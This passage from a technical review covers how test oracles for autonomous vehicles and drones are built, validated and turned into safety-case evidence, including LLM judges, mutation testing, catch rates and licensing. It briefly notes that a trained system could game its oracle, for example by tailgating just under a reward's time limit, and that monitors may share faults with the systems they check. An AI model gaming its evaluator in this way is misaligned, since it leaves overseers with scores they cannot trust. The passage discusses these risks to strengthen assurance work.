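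A model that misunderstands a statement may misunderstand it again as the judge, and so pass its own mistake. Ahmed and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies. The overall scores changed little, although some judges were stricter than others. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the scores, but all three judges could still share the same mistakes.

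Some of the failures came from the documents. Under one OpenAI statement, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When a test called for help in an emergency, models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its intent. The judges could also be seen as correct, since the instructions did go beyond generic advice. Either way, the low score shows that the statement needs rewriting, not that the models failed to help. A developer who trained a model to raise the score might make it less useful in an emergency.

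A more precise statement was easier to apply. OpenAI's document said that a refusal should usually be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. Anthropic's models often broke this rule with longer refusals. This is a difference between products rather than a fault, because Anthropic had never promised to follow OpenAI's style guide.

### Which use is better for certification?

The main argument for translation is that people can inspect the result. If a model mistranslated rules at the same rate as the full TARGET pipeline, a code of 300 rules would contain about 24 errors. To find them, lawyers and engineers would have to review the 300 translations once. They could then freeze the approved version and run it on a million traces. If a model judged those traces directly, people could not review all million verdicts, and checking a sample might miss rare but serious mistakes.

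Reviewers have to check the code itself, though. In the method by Zin and colleagues, the model also writes a plain-language explanation, which helps lawyers who cannot read Prolog. But the explanation could be right and the code wrong, as with the German braking rule whose formula left out obstacles other than vehicles. Reviewers could guard against this by running the code on a few traces for which they already know the right verdict.

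A language model acting as the oracle is harder to keep fixed than an oracle it has written. Researchers can make a model's choice of words deterministic, as Zin and colleagues did, but its verdicts may still change when the company that runs it updates the model. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that companies may serve compressed versions of their models without disclosing it. Testers can avoid such changes by keeping their own copy of a model whose weights are available to download. This makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't explain them, and a small change to the wording of the standard may still change the result.

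Both uses can hide errors that the oracle shares with the system under test. Developers already use vision-language models in driving software, so a car and its oracle could be built on the same model and miss the same hazard. Translation can cause the same problem if the car and the oracle rely on the same translated text. Jian and colleagues used their pipeline both to build the compliance monitor and to add legal requirements to navigation maps for autonomous vehicles, so a mistranslated requirement could cause errors in both the car and its monitor.

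Judges can, however, assess parts of good driving that nobody has managed to write down. The safest way to use this ability may be to run a judge alongside the translated rules and have a person review their disagreements. If the lane-keeping rule fails a car for leaving room around a stopped vehicle but the judge passes it, the reviewer can add an exception to the rule. The next version of the oracle would handle the case without the judge. Cases that the rule and the judge both get wrong would still go unnoticed.

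## How can the oracle itself be shown to be right?

An oracle can be wrong whether a lawyer, an engineer or a language model wrote its rules. Even a simple rule can fail in several ways. The examples below use the rule that a car must stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistaken or incomplete requirement | Nobody considered that cars need a longer gap on ice |
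| Faulty translation | The formula uses the front vehicle's speed instead of the following car's |
| Wrong measurement | The sensors place the front vehicle 5 metres too far away |
| Badly chosen threshold | Two seconds is too short for a loaded lorry |
| Outdated standard | The law now requires three seconds |

An incomplete requirement is easy to overlook because every test may still pass. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft was told to circle a navigation point but flew a correctly shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles (about 16 km) away. The manoeuvre's tests still passed because they checked the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the pattern, but not where it flew them.

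### Nine real violations in a thousand reports

These errors make an oracle miss violations or report violations that did not happen. Its *catch rate* is the share of real violations it reports, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable behaviours it reports as violations. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if its catch rate is 100% and complete if its false-alarm rate is zero.

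Suppose a car drives through 100,000 simulated scenarios and commits 10 real violations. The oracle catches 90% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Real violations | Acceptable behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not reported | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the reports are real violations. If each report takes five minutes to review, a person will need 84 hours to find the nine violations and will dismiss about 111 false alarms for each violation found. The tenth violation is among the 98,991 scenarios that passed, and a random check of 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

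If $p$ is the share of scenarios with a violation, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are real is

$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

If testers chose scenarios so difficult that the car broke a rule in 10% of them, 91% of the same oracle's reports would be real violations. An oracle that looks reliable on difficult scenarios may therefore overwhelm its users with false alarms in ordinary driving.

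False alarms can also mislead an automated search for failures. If the oracle misjudges distances in rain, a search for bad scores will generate more and more rainy scenes, and the developers will learn about the oracle's faults instead of the car's.

A looser threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more violations. *GAssert* (2021) describes a tool that automatically improves assertions in ordinary programs and favours those with no false alarms, because each false alarm leads to laborious debugging. The improved assertions raised no false alarms and missed, on average, 40% fewer faults than the originals. The second figure matters because an oracle that passed everything would also raise no false alarms. *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026), which covers programs with partly random outputs, recommends that researchers state the false-alarm rate an oracle is designed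 for, show that it achieves this rate, and report how many faults it catches.

### Planting known faults

Testers can estimate a catch rate by *mutation testing*, in which they put small faults into a system and check whether the tests detect them. Each faulty version is called a *mutant*. Jahangirova and Tonella's *OASIs* presents a tool that uses mutants to find faults an assertion misses, and generates new test cases to find correct behaviour the assertion rejects. A person then revises the assertion and runs the tool again. On average, this process raised the share of faults that the oracles detected by 48.6%.

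Tests can miss a mutant even when the oracle is good. In one part of Canedo's simulator, the tests missed 32 distinct mutants, but 15 of these were in functions that the tests never ran, so no oracle could have caught them. *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) therefore reports separately whether the tests used the relevant messages, whether they created the conditions for each fault, and whether they detected it.

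*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes planting faults in the messages between a car's software modules. For example, a tester could delete an obstacle from the perception module's output for one second, so that the planner does not receive it. Shin has not yet tested the proposal. Simulators can also produce slightly different runs from the same starting point, which makes it hard to tell whether the fault changed anything. Nobody has established that tests which catch simple planted faults in driving systems also catch complex real ones.

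Normative oracles pose a further problem, because a planted fault is not necessarily a violation. If the car was already waiting at a red light when the obstacle disappeared, it may have behaved correctly, and the oracle should then pass it. Someone has to judge the car's behaviour before counting a pass as a missed violation.

Testers could avoid some of this difficulty by editing the trace instead of changing the car. They could take a recording of a correct stop and move the stopping point two metres past the line, so they know which rule the edited trace breaks. They could also test the oracle's threshold by moving the stopping point a few centimetres at a time. However, edited traces contain only the violations testers thought of, and some of the traces may be physically impossible.

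### What counts as seeing a truck?

An oracle for driving also depends on accurate position data. A simulator can supply exact positions, but on a real road they come from sensors, which can be wrong. In the earlier trace where the smallest gap was 37 metres, if the sensors had placed the front car 5 metres too far away, they would have measured 42 metres, and the oracle would have wrongly passed the car under the 40-metre rule.

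Testers evaluate perception software by comparing the objects it detects with a reference list, often made by people who label the recordings. A detected object with no match on the list is a false positive, and a listed object the software missed is a false negative. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the many decisions behind these counts.

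Suppose a truck is 12 metres long and the software detects only the rear 4 metres. The centre of the detected object is then 4 metres from the centre of the truck. The tracking test for nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, requires the centres to be within 2 metres. It would therefore record both a false positive and a false negative, even though the software had correctly located the rear of the truck, the part that matters to a car behind it. The limit also varies between tests. Hoss used 1.5 metres in an earlier test, so a car detected 1.8 metres from its true position would match under the nuScenes limit but not under his.

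Timing can matter just as much. Testers can compare a detection with the scene when the sensor recorded it or when the result reached the planner. If processing takes 0.1 seconds, a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres. The first method ignores this delay, while the second could count a correct detection as two errors, a miss and a false detection. Testers must also decide whether to count a cyclist hidden behind a truck as a miss, and how far from the road a pedestrian must be to be ignored.

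Hoss did not measure how much these choices change published results, but his examples show that two laboratories could report different error rates for the same software even if both calculated correctly. He also found that several details of his own earlier test had never been published.

### Replaying cases and asking people

Testers can run an oracle on recordings that people have already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, or on historical crashes and near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN's driver models. This directly measures how often the oracle misses violations and how often it raises false alarms, but small collections give imprecise estimates. If an oracle catches all of 20 labelled violations, its catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 acceptable drives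 without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. These calculations assume that the recordings represent the situations in which testers will use the oracle. Old labels can't reveal that a standard is outdated, because they reflect the same standard.

Labels for good driving have to come from people's opinions. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) collected 126 measures from research on human drivers and checked which matched people's ratings of autonomous driving. They then used mutation testing to turn the best measures into oracles, as Jahangirova later explained in *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*. The ratings and the mutation testing are both useful checks, but driving that seems good to a rater may not be safe.

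Replays can also test an oracle that assigns blame, such as the one in *MoDitector* (2025), which identifies the module that caused a simulated crash. To check a verdict that blamed the perception module, the researchers reran the scenario with the true positions of objects in place of the module's output. They concluded that the oracle identified the responsible modules accurately. The check seems weaker for the planning module, because the researchers replaced its output with immediate braking. Braking could prevent the crash even if the real cause was a pedestrian missed by the perception module, and the replay would then appear to confirm a wrong verdict.

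Expert review of the rules is less reliable than it sounds. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of temporal-logic rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether each set allowed only winning plans, allowed a losing plan, or allowed no plan at all. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the sets allowed only winning plans, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

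Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Missing a faulty rule is the worse mistake for an oracle's reviewers, whose job is to find such rules. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the symbols into English or presenting them as a decision tree made no significant difference. The task was probably harder than checking a single traffic rule, because participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed. Also, only 13 participants were familiar with formal methods. Even so, an expert's approval of a set of formulas is weak evidence that they are right.

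It may be better to show reviewers examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents software that finds a trace on which two possible formulas give different verdicts and asks the user whether the behaviour is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every formula that conflicts with it. For instance, if a reviewer accepts a trace in which a car lets its gap shrink to 37 metres and restores it a second later, the rule cannot be "always at least 40 metres". The reviewer needs to know what the rule is meant to achieve but doesn't have to read any logic.

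Software can also prove that rules do not contradict each other in certain ways, as Feng and colleagues did for care robots. This is worth doing, but consistent rules can still be wrong. Britain's rules for driving on the left are consistent, but following them in Germany would cause crashes.

### An expectation that moves with the fault

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, but its speedometer reads 25. The car tries to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, so it leaves 50 metres instead of 60. If the oracle takes the speed from the car's log, it will also calculate that 50 metres is enough and record a pass. More tests will not reveal the fault, because the oracle repeats the car's error every time.

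Canedo found the same problem in the air traffic simulator. One test checked that the width of an aircraft's holding pattern was within 6% of the expected width. But it calculated the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed, using the simulator's own formula for turns. When a planted fault reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the pattern became 24% narrower. The expected width shrank by the same amount, so the test passed. If $m$ is the measured width, $e$ the expected width and $k$ the factor by which the fault changes both, then

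$$\frac{km}{ke} = \frac{m}{e}$$

Canedo replaced the expected values with ones calculated from published procedures, without adding new checks. The tests then caught 21 of 46 mutants instead of 12. He also tried the reverse on a different part of the simulator, making a good test read a timer from the code it was testing. That test then caught 14 of 19 mutants instead of 18. Because the effect appeared in both directions, the first improvement is unlikely to have been a coincidence.

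The numbers are small, though, and come from one system with one author. Eight of the nine newly caught mutants produced the same symptom, a wrong speed, so they are closer to one discovery than eight. Self-reference was also often harmless. Two of the six cases that Canedo examined accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants recovered.

An oracle is independent of the system under test if a mistake in the system does not also cause a mistake in the oracle. For example, the oracle can safely read positions from a simulator if the simulator is separate from the system. As with pseudo-oracles, having a different team write the oracle helps only if the two teams do not share a mistake, such as a misreading of the law.

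A second oracle is also more useful when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose one with the same error rates rechecks the 1,009 reports from the earlier example. If its errors are independent, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 real violations and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms, leaving reviewers about 18 reports to read. If both oracles rely on the same faulty measurements, the second might confirm nearly all of the false alarms.

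Disagreements between oracles can show where to look for mistakes, but they may also reflect different aims. Evans and colleagues compared three driving oracles that had different purposes, so the differences in their rankings do not prove that any of the oracles was faulty.

### When the product absorbs the check

Developers sometimes find a test so useful that they build it into the product. Tate and colleagues warn that the new feature then needs its own standard and external oracle, and give the Boeing 787 as an example of what can happen without them.

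The 787's transponder broadcasts its position to air traffic controllers. According to FlightGlobal, the data packets that reached the transponder after a planned turn occasionally contained the latitude or the longitude, but not both. The transponder then estimated the position by assuming that the aircraft had stayed on its old course, until a complete packet arrived. In July 2014, Canadian controllers saw a 787 appear to stray up to 38 nautical miles (70 km) from its route. The pilots insisted that they were on course, and the aircraft's position on the controllers' screens jumped back to the planned route.

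Canada's air traffic control organisation barred 787s from using the reduced separation distances available to other aircraft with such transponders. Boeing corrected the software but denied that there was a safety hazard, because controllers also had radar and other systems.

In IDA's account, the developers had an oracle that checked whether the data packets were correctly aligned. They built it into a routine for handling misaligned packets, but neither set a standard for how well the routine should work nor monitored it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. A new oracle might have limited how long the transponder could use an estimate. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute, so an estimate that is harmless for a second can be badly wrong after a few minutes.

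### Tuning a system to its oracle

A related danger is that developers may train or tune a system on the oracle that will later judge it. Suppose a car has 100 faults and its oracle can detect 90 of them. If the developers fix every fault the oracle reports, 10 faults remain and the oracle can detect none of them. Its catch rate for this car has fallen from 90% to zero, so even though nobody cheated, a clean result now provides little evidence about the remaining faults.

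Automated training can also create new faults. If a program earns rewards for restoring a 40-metre gap within 3 seconds, it could learn to tailgate for 2.9 seconds at a time.

There seems to be little direct evidence of how much this affects driving oracles. The comparison by Evans and colleagues offers a hint. Students had written the programs for a course whose marking scheme was one of the oracles, and some of the programs ranked considerably worse under another oracle. But the study was not designed to test for tuning, and the oracles' different aims could equally explain the result.

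The obvious precaution is to keep some scenarios, and preferably a separately written oracle, away from the developers until the final assessment. Both should be used sparingly, since repeated corrections after failed assessments would eventually tune the car to the new oracle too. The same separation applies to improving an oracle. Canedo notes that Terragni and colleagues used one mutation tool to improve their oracles and a different one to validate them. The need for separation is a difficulty for IDA's proposal, in which normative oracles guide development from an early stage and then help to justify the licence.

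### Who checks the checker?

Any method of checking an oracle can itself be wrong. Labels contain mistakes, and Hoss suggests measuring their accuracy with a still better system, a "reference of the reference", which could also contain mistakes. In the companion volume by Tate and colleagues, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki ask who will guard the guardians, in their case monitors that switch a system to safer behaviour. They answer that developers must verify the monitors by other means.

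Canedo ran into this problem while writing about it. He had a program to check the figures in his paper against the original test reports, but an early version used outdated reports. Its results were consistent with each other but differed from the draft on five figures, and it could not signal a failure because it only printed a table.

Checking each oracle with another has no logical end, but the checks can become much simpler than the original problem. Deciding how a car should drive through a town is hard, but measuring with a tape whether it stopped before a line is fairly easy. A tester can use such measurements to validate the oracle's sensors, and can plant violations to test its formula.

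In practice, therefore, the oracle needs its own argument and evidence, like any other safety-critical tool. Testers might claim that a stop-sign oracle catches at least 95% of violations at ordinary junctions in daylight, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The evidence would include the source of each rule and threshold, the results on labelled and edited traces, the accuracy of the measurements, and anything that the oracle shares with the car. The claim would not cover snow if the recordings contained none. If the law, the sensors or the car's intended use changed, the testers would have to check which parts of the argument still held.

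## How does an oracle's record become evidence in a safety case?

Once testers have reason to trust an oracle, they can use its verdicts to argue that the system is fit for use. But Tate (2019) writes in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that "a pile of evidence is not an argument." A thousand passed tests show that a system met the oracle's standard a thousand times, but someone still has to explain why meeting that standard supports the claim in the safety case.

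### A small case for a drone

Tate and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system will not crash into obstacles. No test could establish that it never will, so suppose the developers of a delivery drone make a more limited claim.

| Part of the case | For the drone |
|---|---|
| Claim | By day, in light wind over flat terrain, it hits an obstacle on at most one flight in 10,000 |
| Trace | The drone's path, with an independent survey of the obstacles |
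| Oracle's score | Smallest distance to any obstacle, minus 2 metres |
| Evidence | 30,000 flights without a negative score |
| Argument | A drone that stays 2 metres away has hit nothing, and the test flights resemble the flights it will make in use |

The oracle turns 30,000 recordings into evidence by applying a standard to them. The standard is stricter than the claim because it counts a near miss as a violation, and its 2-metre margin leaves some room for errors in the measured positions. But if the survey omits a new power line, the drone could pass a metre below it and still get a good score. The safety argument therefore has to cover the survey as well as the drone.

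Developers can also support the main claim with narrower ones, such as IDA's example that the system can detect man-made structures in flight. They would also need claims about trees and about what the drone does after it detects something. Gaps between such claims are easy to miss. The companion volume by Tate and colleagues describes a drone that follows roads, using one licensed program to locate itself and another to plan paths around trees and wires. Even if both programs work perfectly, the drone could still hit a car coming along the road.

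### How much a clean record shows

Let $p$ be the true violation rate per flight. If the flights are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The drone's 30,000 clean flights are therefore just enough to support its claim of one in 10,000, and a claim of one in a million would need about three million flights. A simulator that completed one flight per second could run those in 35 days. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it may be feasible to test a complete system enough if testers can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation they trust. Even then, some targets are out of reach.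 Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the assessors knew before the tests. A single violation raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the claim of one in a million would then need 4.7 million flights.

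An oracle that misses violations makes the record look cleaner than it is. With a catch rate of $s$, the chance that a flight produces a reported violation is $ps$ instead of $p$, so the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

| Catch rate | Clean flights needed to claim one in a million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million |
| 90% | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 million |

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the $3/n$ rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular harm, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

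Testers have to estimate the catch rate too. A cautious tester who knows only that an oracle caught all 20 of 20 labelled violations would assume a catch rate of 86%, the lower limit, and plan for 3.5 million flights. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a study of imperfect automated judges for language models, proves that a statistical test has less power when testers estimate the judge's error rates than when they know them exactly. Its main remedy is to collect more labelled examples.

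An oracle's average catch rate can hide a kind of failure that it never catches. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that statistical guarantees apply only to the kinds of failure that the test can recognise. If the drone's oracle catches every near miss with a tree but none with a wire, then $s$ is zero for wires, and no number of clean flights can bound how often near misses with wires occur.

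False alarms also matter, because people have to dismiss every one before they can call a record clean. If they sometimes dismiss a real violation, the whole process catches a smaller share of violations than the oracle does alone.

The record also needs enough detail to distinguish kinds of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log recording only "four errors" would not distinguish this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

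Judging an intervention is harder than judging a decision to do nothing. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the analysts do this correctly.

### Do the tests resemble the missions?

Every bound above assumes that the runs are independent. Decisions made a fraction of a second apart in one flight are not independent, because the drone faces almost the same scene each time. Testers can reduce this problem by counting flights instead of decisions and by varying the flights.

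Representativeness is the weaker assumption, because more testing of the same kind doesn't fix it. Suppose 5% of the drone's real flights pass a power line, and it hits the line on one in 100 of those. Its true crash rate is one in 2,000 flights. If the test routes include no power lines, the drone could complete three million flights without a crash, and the formula would give a bound 500 times lower than the true rate.

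Testers could test each condition separately and weight the results by how often it occurs, but IDA objects to sampling because these frequencies are usually unknown. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the distribution would have to cover the machine's internal status, mission and training data as well as its surroundings. Tate adds that testers do not even know all the relevant factors. The system also partly determines which conditions it encounters. A drone that plans lower routes will encounter more wires, so a software update could change the distribution even if nothing in the city changes.

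Despite the objection, the bound still holds for the mix of flights that testers ran, provided they report the mix. But an authority that wants a claim about real missions will need other evidence. As a precedent, Sparrow and colleagues note that the armed forces field systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, although confirming such figures by testing would be infeasible.

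### Evidence beyond a passed final test

The companion volume by Tate and colleagues lists four kinds of evidence that could count towards a licence in addition to successful tests.

*Evidence from design* usually comes from mathematical proof. Developers might prove that the drone's planner never chooses a route through space that its map marks as occupied. The proof covers every possible map, including those no tester tried. The corresponding oracle checks that the developers applied the method correctly, so it may be a quality check during development or manufacture that involves no flight observations. The evidence misleads if people think it shows more than the developers proved. Even if the planner satisfies the theorem, the drone could fly into a tree that was missing from the map.

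*Historical consistency* means that the system has met its requirements steadily, or increasingly well, throughout its development. A fragile system might pass a single final test by chance. IDA considers a long record more convincing, especially if the scores for components and for the whole system improve together. However, the scores may have improved because developers tuned the system to the oracle, or because later tests were easier.

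*Successful corrective action* means that developers diagnose a problem and fix it without causing new problems that other oracles detect. This suggests that the developers understand why their system behaves as it does, which a passed test cannot show. Repeated failed fixes suggest that they don't. But a repair may be narrower than it looks. If developers respond to a collision with a crane by teaching the drone to recognise cranes, it may still hit a pylon even though it will pass the next crane test.

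Retesting after each repair also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a drone has a 5% chance of passing a long test despite an unacceptable violation rate, and the developers make ten repairs that don't lower that rate. If they repeat the whole test after each repair, the chance of passing at least one of the ten retests is about 40%. The safety case should therefore report the failed attempts.

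*Demonstrated robustness* means acceptable behaviour in conditions outside the system's past experience. IDA considers a graceful response to something unexpected much stronger evidence than success on a planned mission. But the oracle may also be outside its own tested conditions. For example, an obstacle survey made in summer might be badly wrong after heavy snow. The sample will also be small. Even if testers could pick ten unfamiliar conditions at random and the drone passed in all of them, it could still fail in up to 26% of such conditions, at 95% confidence.

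IDA does not say how much weight each kind deserves. Zhao and colleagues offer one way to combine such evidence with test results, starting from a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the $3/n$ rule a driverless car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe.

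Suppose that assessors are already 90% confident, from its design and verification, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To be conservative, the method assumes that if they are wrong, the car is only just worse than human drivers, since that is the hardest failure to expose by driving. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence, $p$ the human rate and $\varepsilon$ the rate 100 times lower. Each fatality-free mile improves the odds slightly, and the required number of miles $n$ satisfies

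$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n} = 19$$

This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the initial confidence is only 10%, it gives 476 million. Strong design evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which developers can verify by conventional methods. The assessors would also need to know how often similarly verified systems later proved faulty.

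### Can a growth curve predict the next version?

A record of historical consistency could be extrapolated with a *software reliability growth model*, which engineers fit to past failures to predict future ones. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. They found the predictions useful for planning tests, but argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

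Disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, or a driver may miss a real danger that, by luck, doesn't cause a crash. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could become rarer partly because drivers are missing things. Scoring every trace with a normative oracle would avoid some of these problems, because its checks don't become less thorough as the software improves.

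The other reason, which applies to any score, is that an overall trend of improvement does not mean every update is an improvement, and the latest version is always the one that matters for safety. Suppose three successive versions of the drone break a rule on 40, 20 and 10 flights per thousand. The curve predicts about 5 for the next version. If that version contains a serious fault, its true rate might be 30, but the prediction will stay at 5 until failures start to accumulate.

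Comparing oracle scores over time also requires that the oracle and the mix of tests stay the same. If developers loosen a threshold to reduce false alarms, the scores will rise even though the drone flies no better. If they kept the old traces, they can correct for this by rescoring them with the new oracle.

IDA's confidence in a long record is compatible with the objections of Zhao and colleagues if the record is evidence about the developers. Years of steady improvement make it more plausible that the developers' next update will be good, and an assessor could reflect this in the initial confidence $\theta$. But a high $\theta$ would be justified only if the model's past predictions had been right about as often as the model implied, and Zhao and colleagues say researchers have rarely checked this at high confidence levels.

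### Widening the licence in steps

Restricting a licence to narrow conditions makes the sampling problem easier, because testers can sample light winds over flat fields much more thoroughly than all weather over all terrain. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. High winds push the drone off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles.

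The authority would first license this drone for light winds over flat terrain. It would then add either heavier winds or terrain with obstacles, but not both, and allow general use only later. Success in each condition separately does not establish that the combination is safe. A planner that leaves 3 metres around every tree may be adequate in still air, and a gust that moves the drone 4 metres sideways may be harmless over a field. In a wood, that gust could push the drone into a tree.

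The companion volume compares this with Maryland's rules for new drivers, who at the time could not drive unsupervised between midnight and 5 a.m. except for purposes such as work or school. An accident or traffic offence restarted their 18-month provisional period.

IDA proposes putting a system into service as soon as it is useful under a restricted licence, then using field data to support a wider licence. Because these data come from real missions, they partly answer the objection about representativeness. But even many flights in light wind provide little evidence of how the system handles gusts. The oracle may also work less well in the field, where it has no exact survey of the obstacles, so the catch rate measured on the test range may not apply.

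A restricted licence also requires a person or system to notice when conditions exceed its limits. Fisher and colleagues, in their work on self-certifying systems, propose that the machine do this itself, using one model of its certified limits and another of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that normally reports 20 times a second slowed to 10, the machine could flag the sensor as faulty and warn its operator or change its mission. The fault would be harder to detect if the sensor reported wrong values at the normal rate.

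### When the requirements or the system change

Tate and colleagues warn that changing requirements during development creates a "double effort". Engineers have to change the system and then license it again, possibly with different restrictions, because the change may have invalidated arguments that the old licence relied on. How much of the evidence remains valid depends on what changed.

| Change | What happens to the old traces |
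|---|---|
| The required clearance rises from 2 to 5 metres, but the drone stays the same | Testers can rescore them with the new oracle |
| The drone gets a new route planner | They describe a different drone, and help only if the new version is probably no worse |
| The drone moves to another city | They help only if the new city is probably no more dangerous |

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more fatality-free miles a new version of a car needs, depending on how confident assessors are that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles from their earlier example. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

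The case for the old version started with 90% confidence in its design. The case for the new version rests only on its relationship to the old one, which leaves a 20% chance that the new version is worse. If the developers could make an equally strong direct case for the new design, they would do better to start again.

Learning makes these changes continuous. The companion volume describes an aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing, so it learns to brake more gently and use more runway. That may be sensible on a long runway but dangerous on a short one. If a system adjusts itself after every flight, a record of 30,000 flights comes from 30,000 slightly different systems, and the current one has flown at most once. An adversary could also teach the system a bad habit when little is at stake and exploit it later.

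Tate and colleagues expect licences for learning systems to limit how much the systems may learn and where they may apply it. Testers would retest the systems periodically, or whenever monitoring showed a growing mismatch between their decisions and the normative oracles. If the new tests supported only a narrower licence, the operator might be able to reset the system to its state when it entered service.

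### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a fixed certification test with a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context. Developers and regulators would revise the list as they learn. The paper compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses, then widens the approval as evidence accumulates.

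Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing uses mathematical models and controlled settings, often before anyone has built the system. Transitional testing puts the system in real or highly realistic surroundings to find situations it cannot handle. Confirmatory testing checks its reliability in ordinary use under close supervision. A surprise at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

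Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. The drone could then land on a delivery robot working in the same streets. Their model needs the probabilities of losing and regaining the connection. If developers start by assuming that these are equal, the model predicts that the drone will complete its mission safely at least 93% of the time. If later tests showed that the probabilities differ, the developers would recalculate that figure.

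The developers might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection at each step is at most 15%. A suburb might meet this limit when a city with dense concrete buildings does not. The developers could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or let the drone land on flat roofs. In the model, a drone that can land on roofs can avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities are. But it may have to wait on a roof for a very long time, so the developers would need to add its battery to the model.

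Bakirtzis and colleagues' proposal has much in common with IDA's licensure. Both tie permission to particular uses and conditions, widen or narrow it as evidence arrives, and continue testing after deployment. Both also reject static certification, in which testing comes late and takes the design as given.

IDA's approach and dynamic certification differ more over the standard of good behaviour. IDA wants normative oracles to provide a stable standard, so that scores from different years are comparable. Dynamic certification lets developers revise the definition of success at any stage. Bakirtzis and colleagues have a good reason for this, because some failures occur when a system does exactly what its designers specified but its users wanted something else. However, a developer whose drone keeps failing could also revise the definition until the drone passes. If developers kept the old traces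 and scored them under both definitions, they could at least tell whether the drone had improved or only the definition had changed.

The stages also produce different kinds of evidence. Transitional tests concentrate on difficult situations, so their failure rate will usually be too high to describe ordinary use, and even if no test fails, the $3/n$ bound does not apply to real missions. Confirmatory tests are closer to a representative sample, but they will include few rare dangers. Adding the two sets of runs together to get a larger $n$ would give a safety case a number with no clear meaning. The proposal has not been tried much so far, since its worked example is a model of a few streets on a grid.

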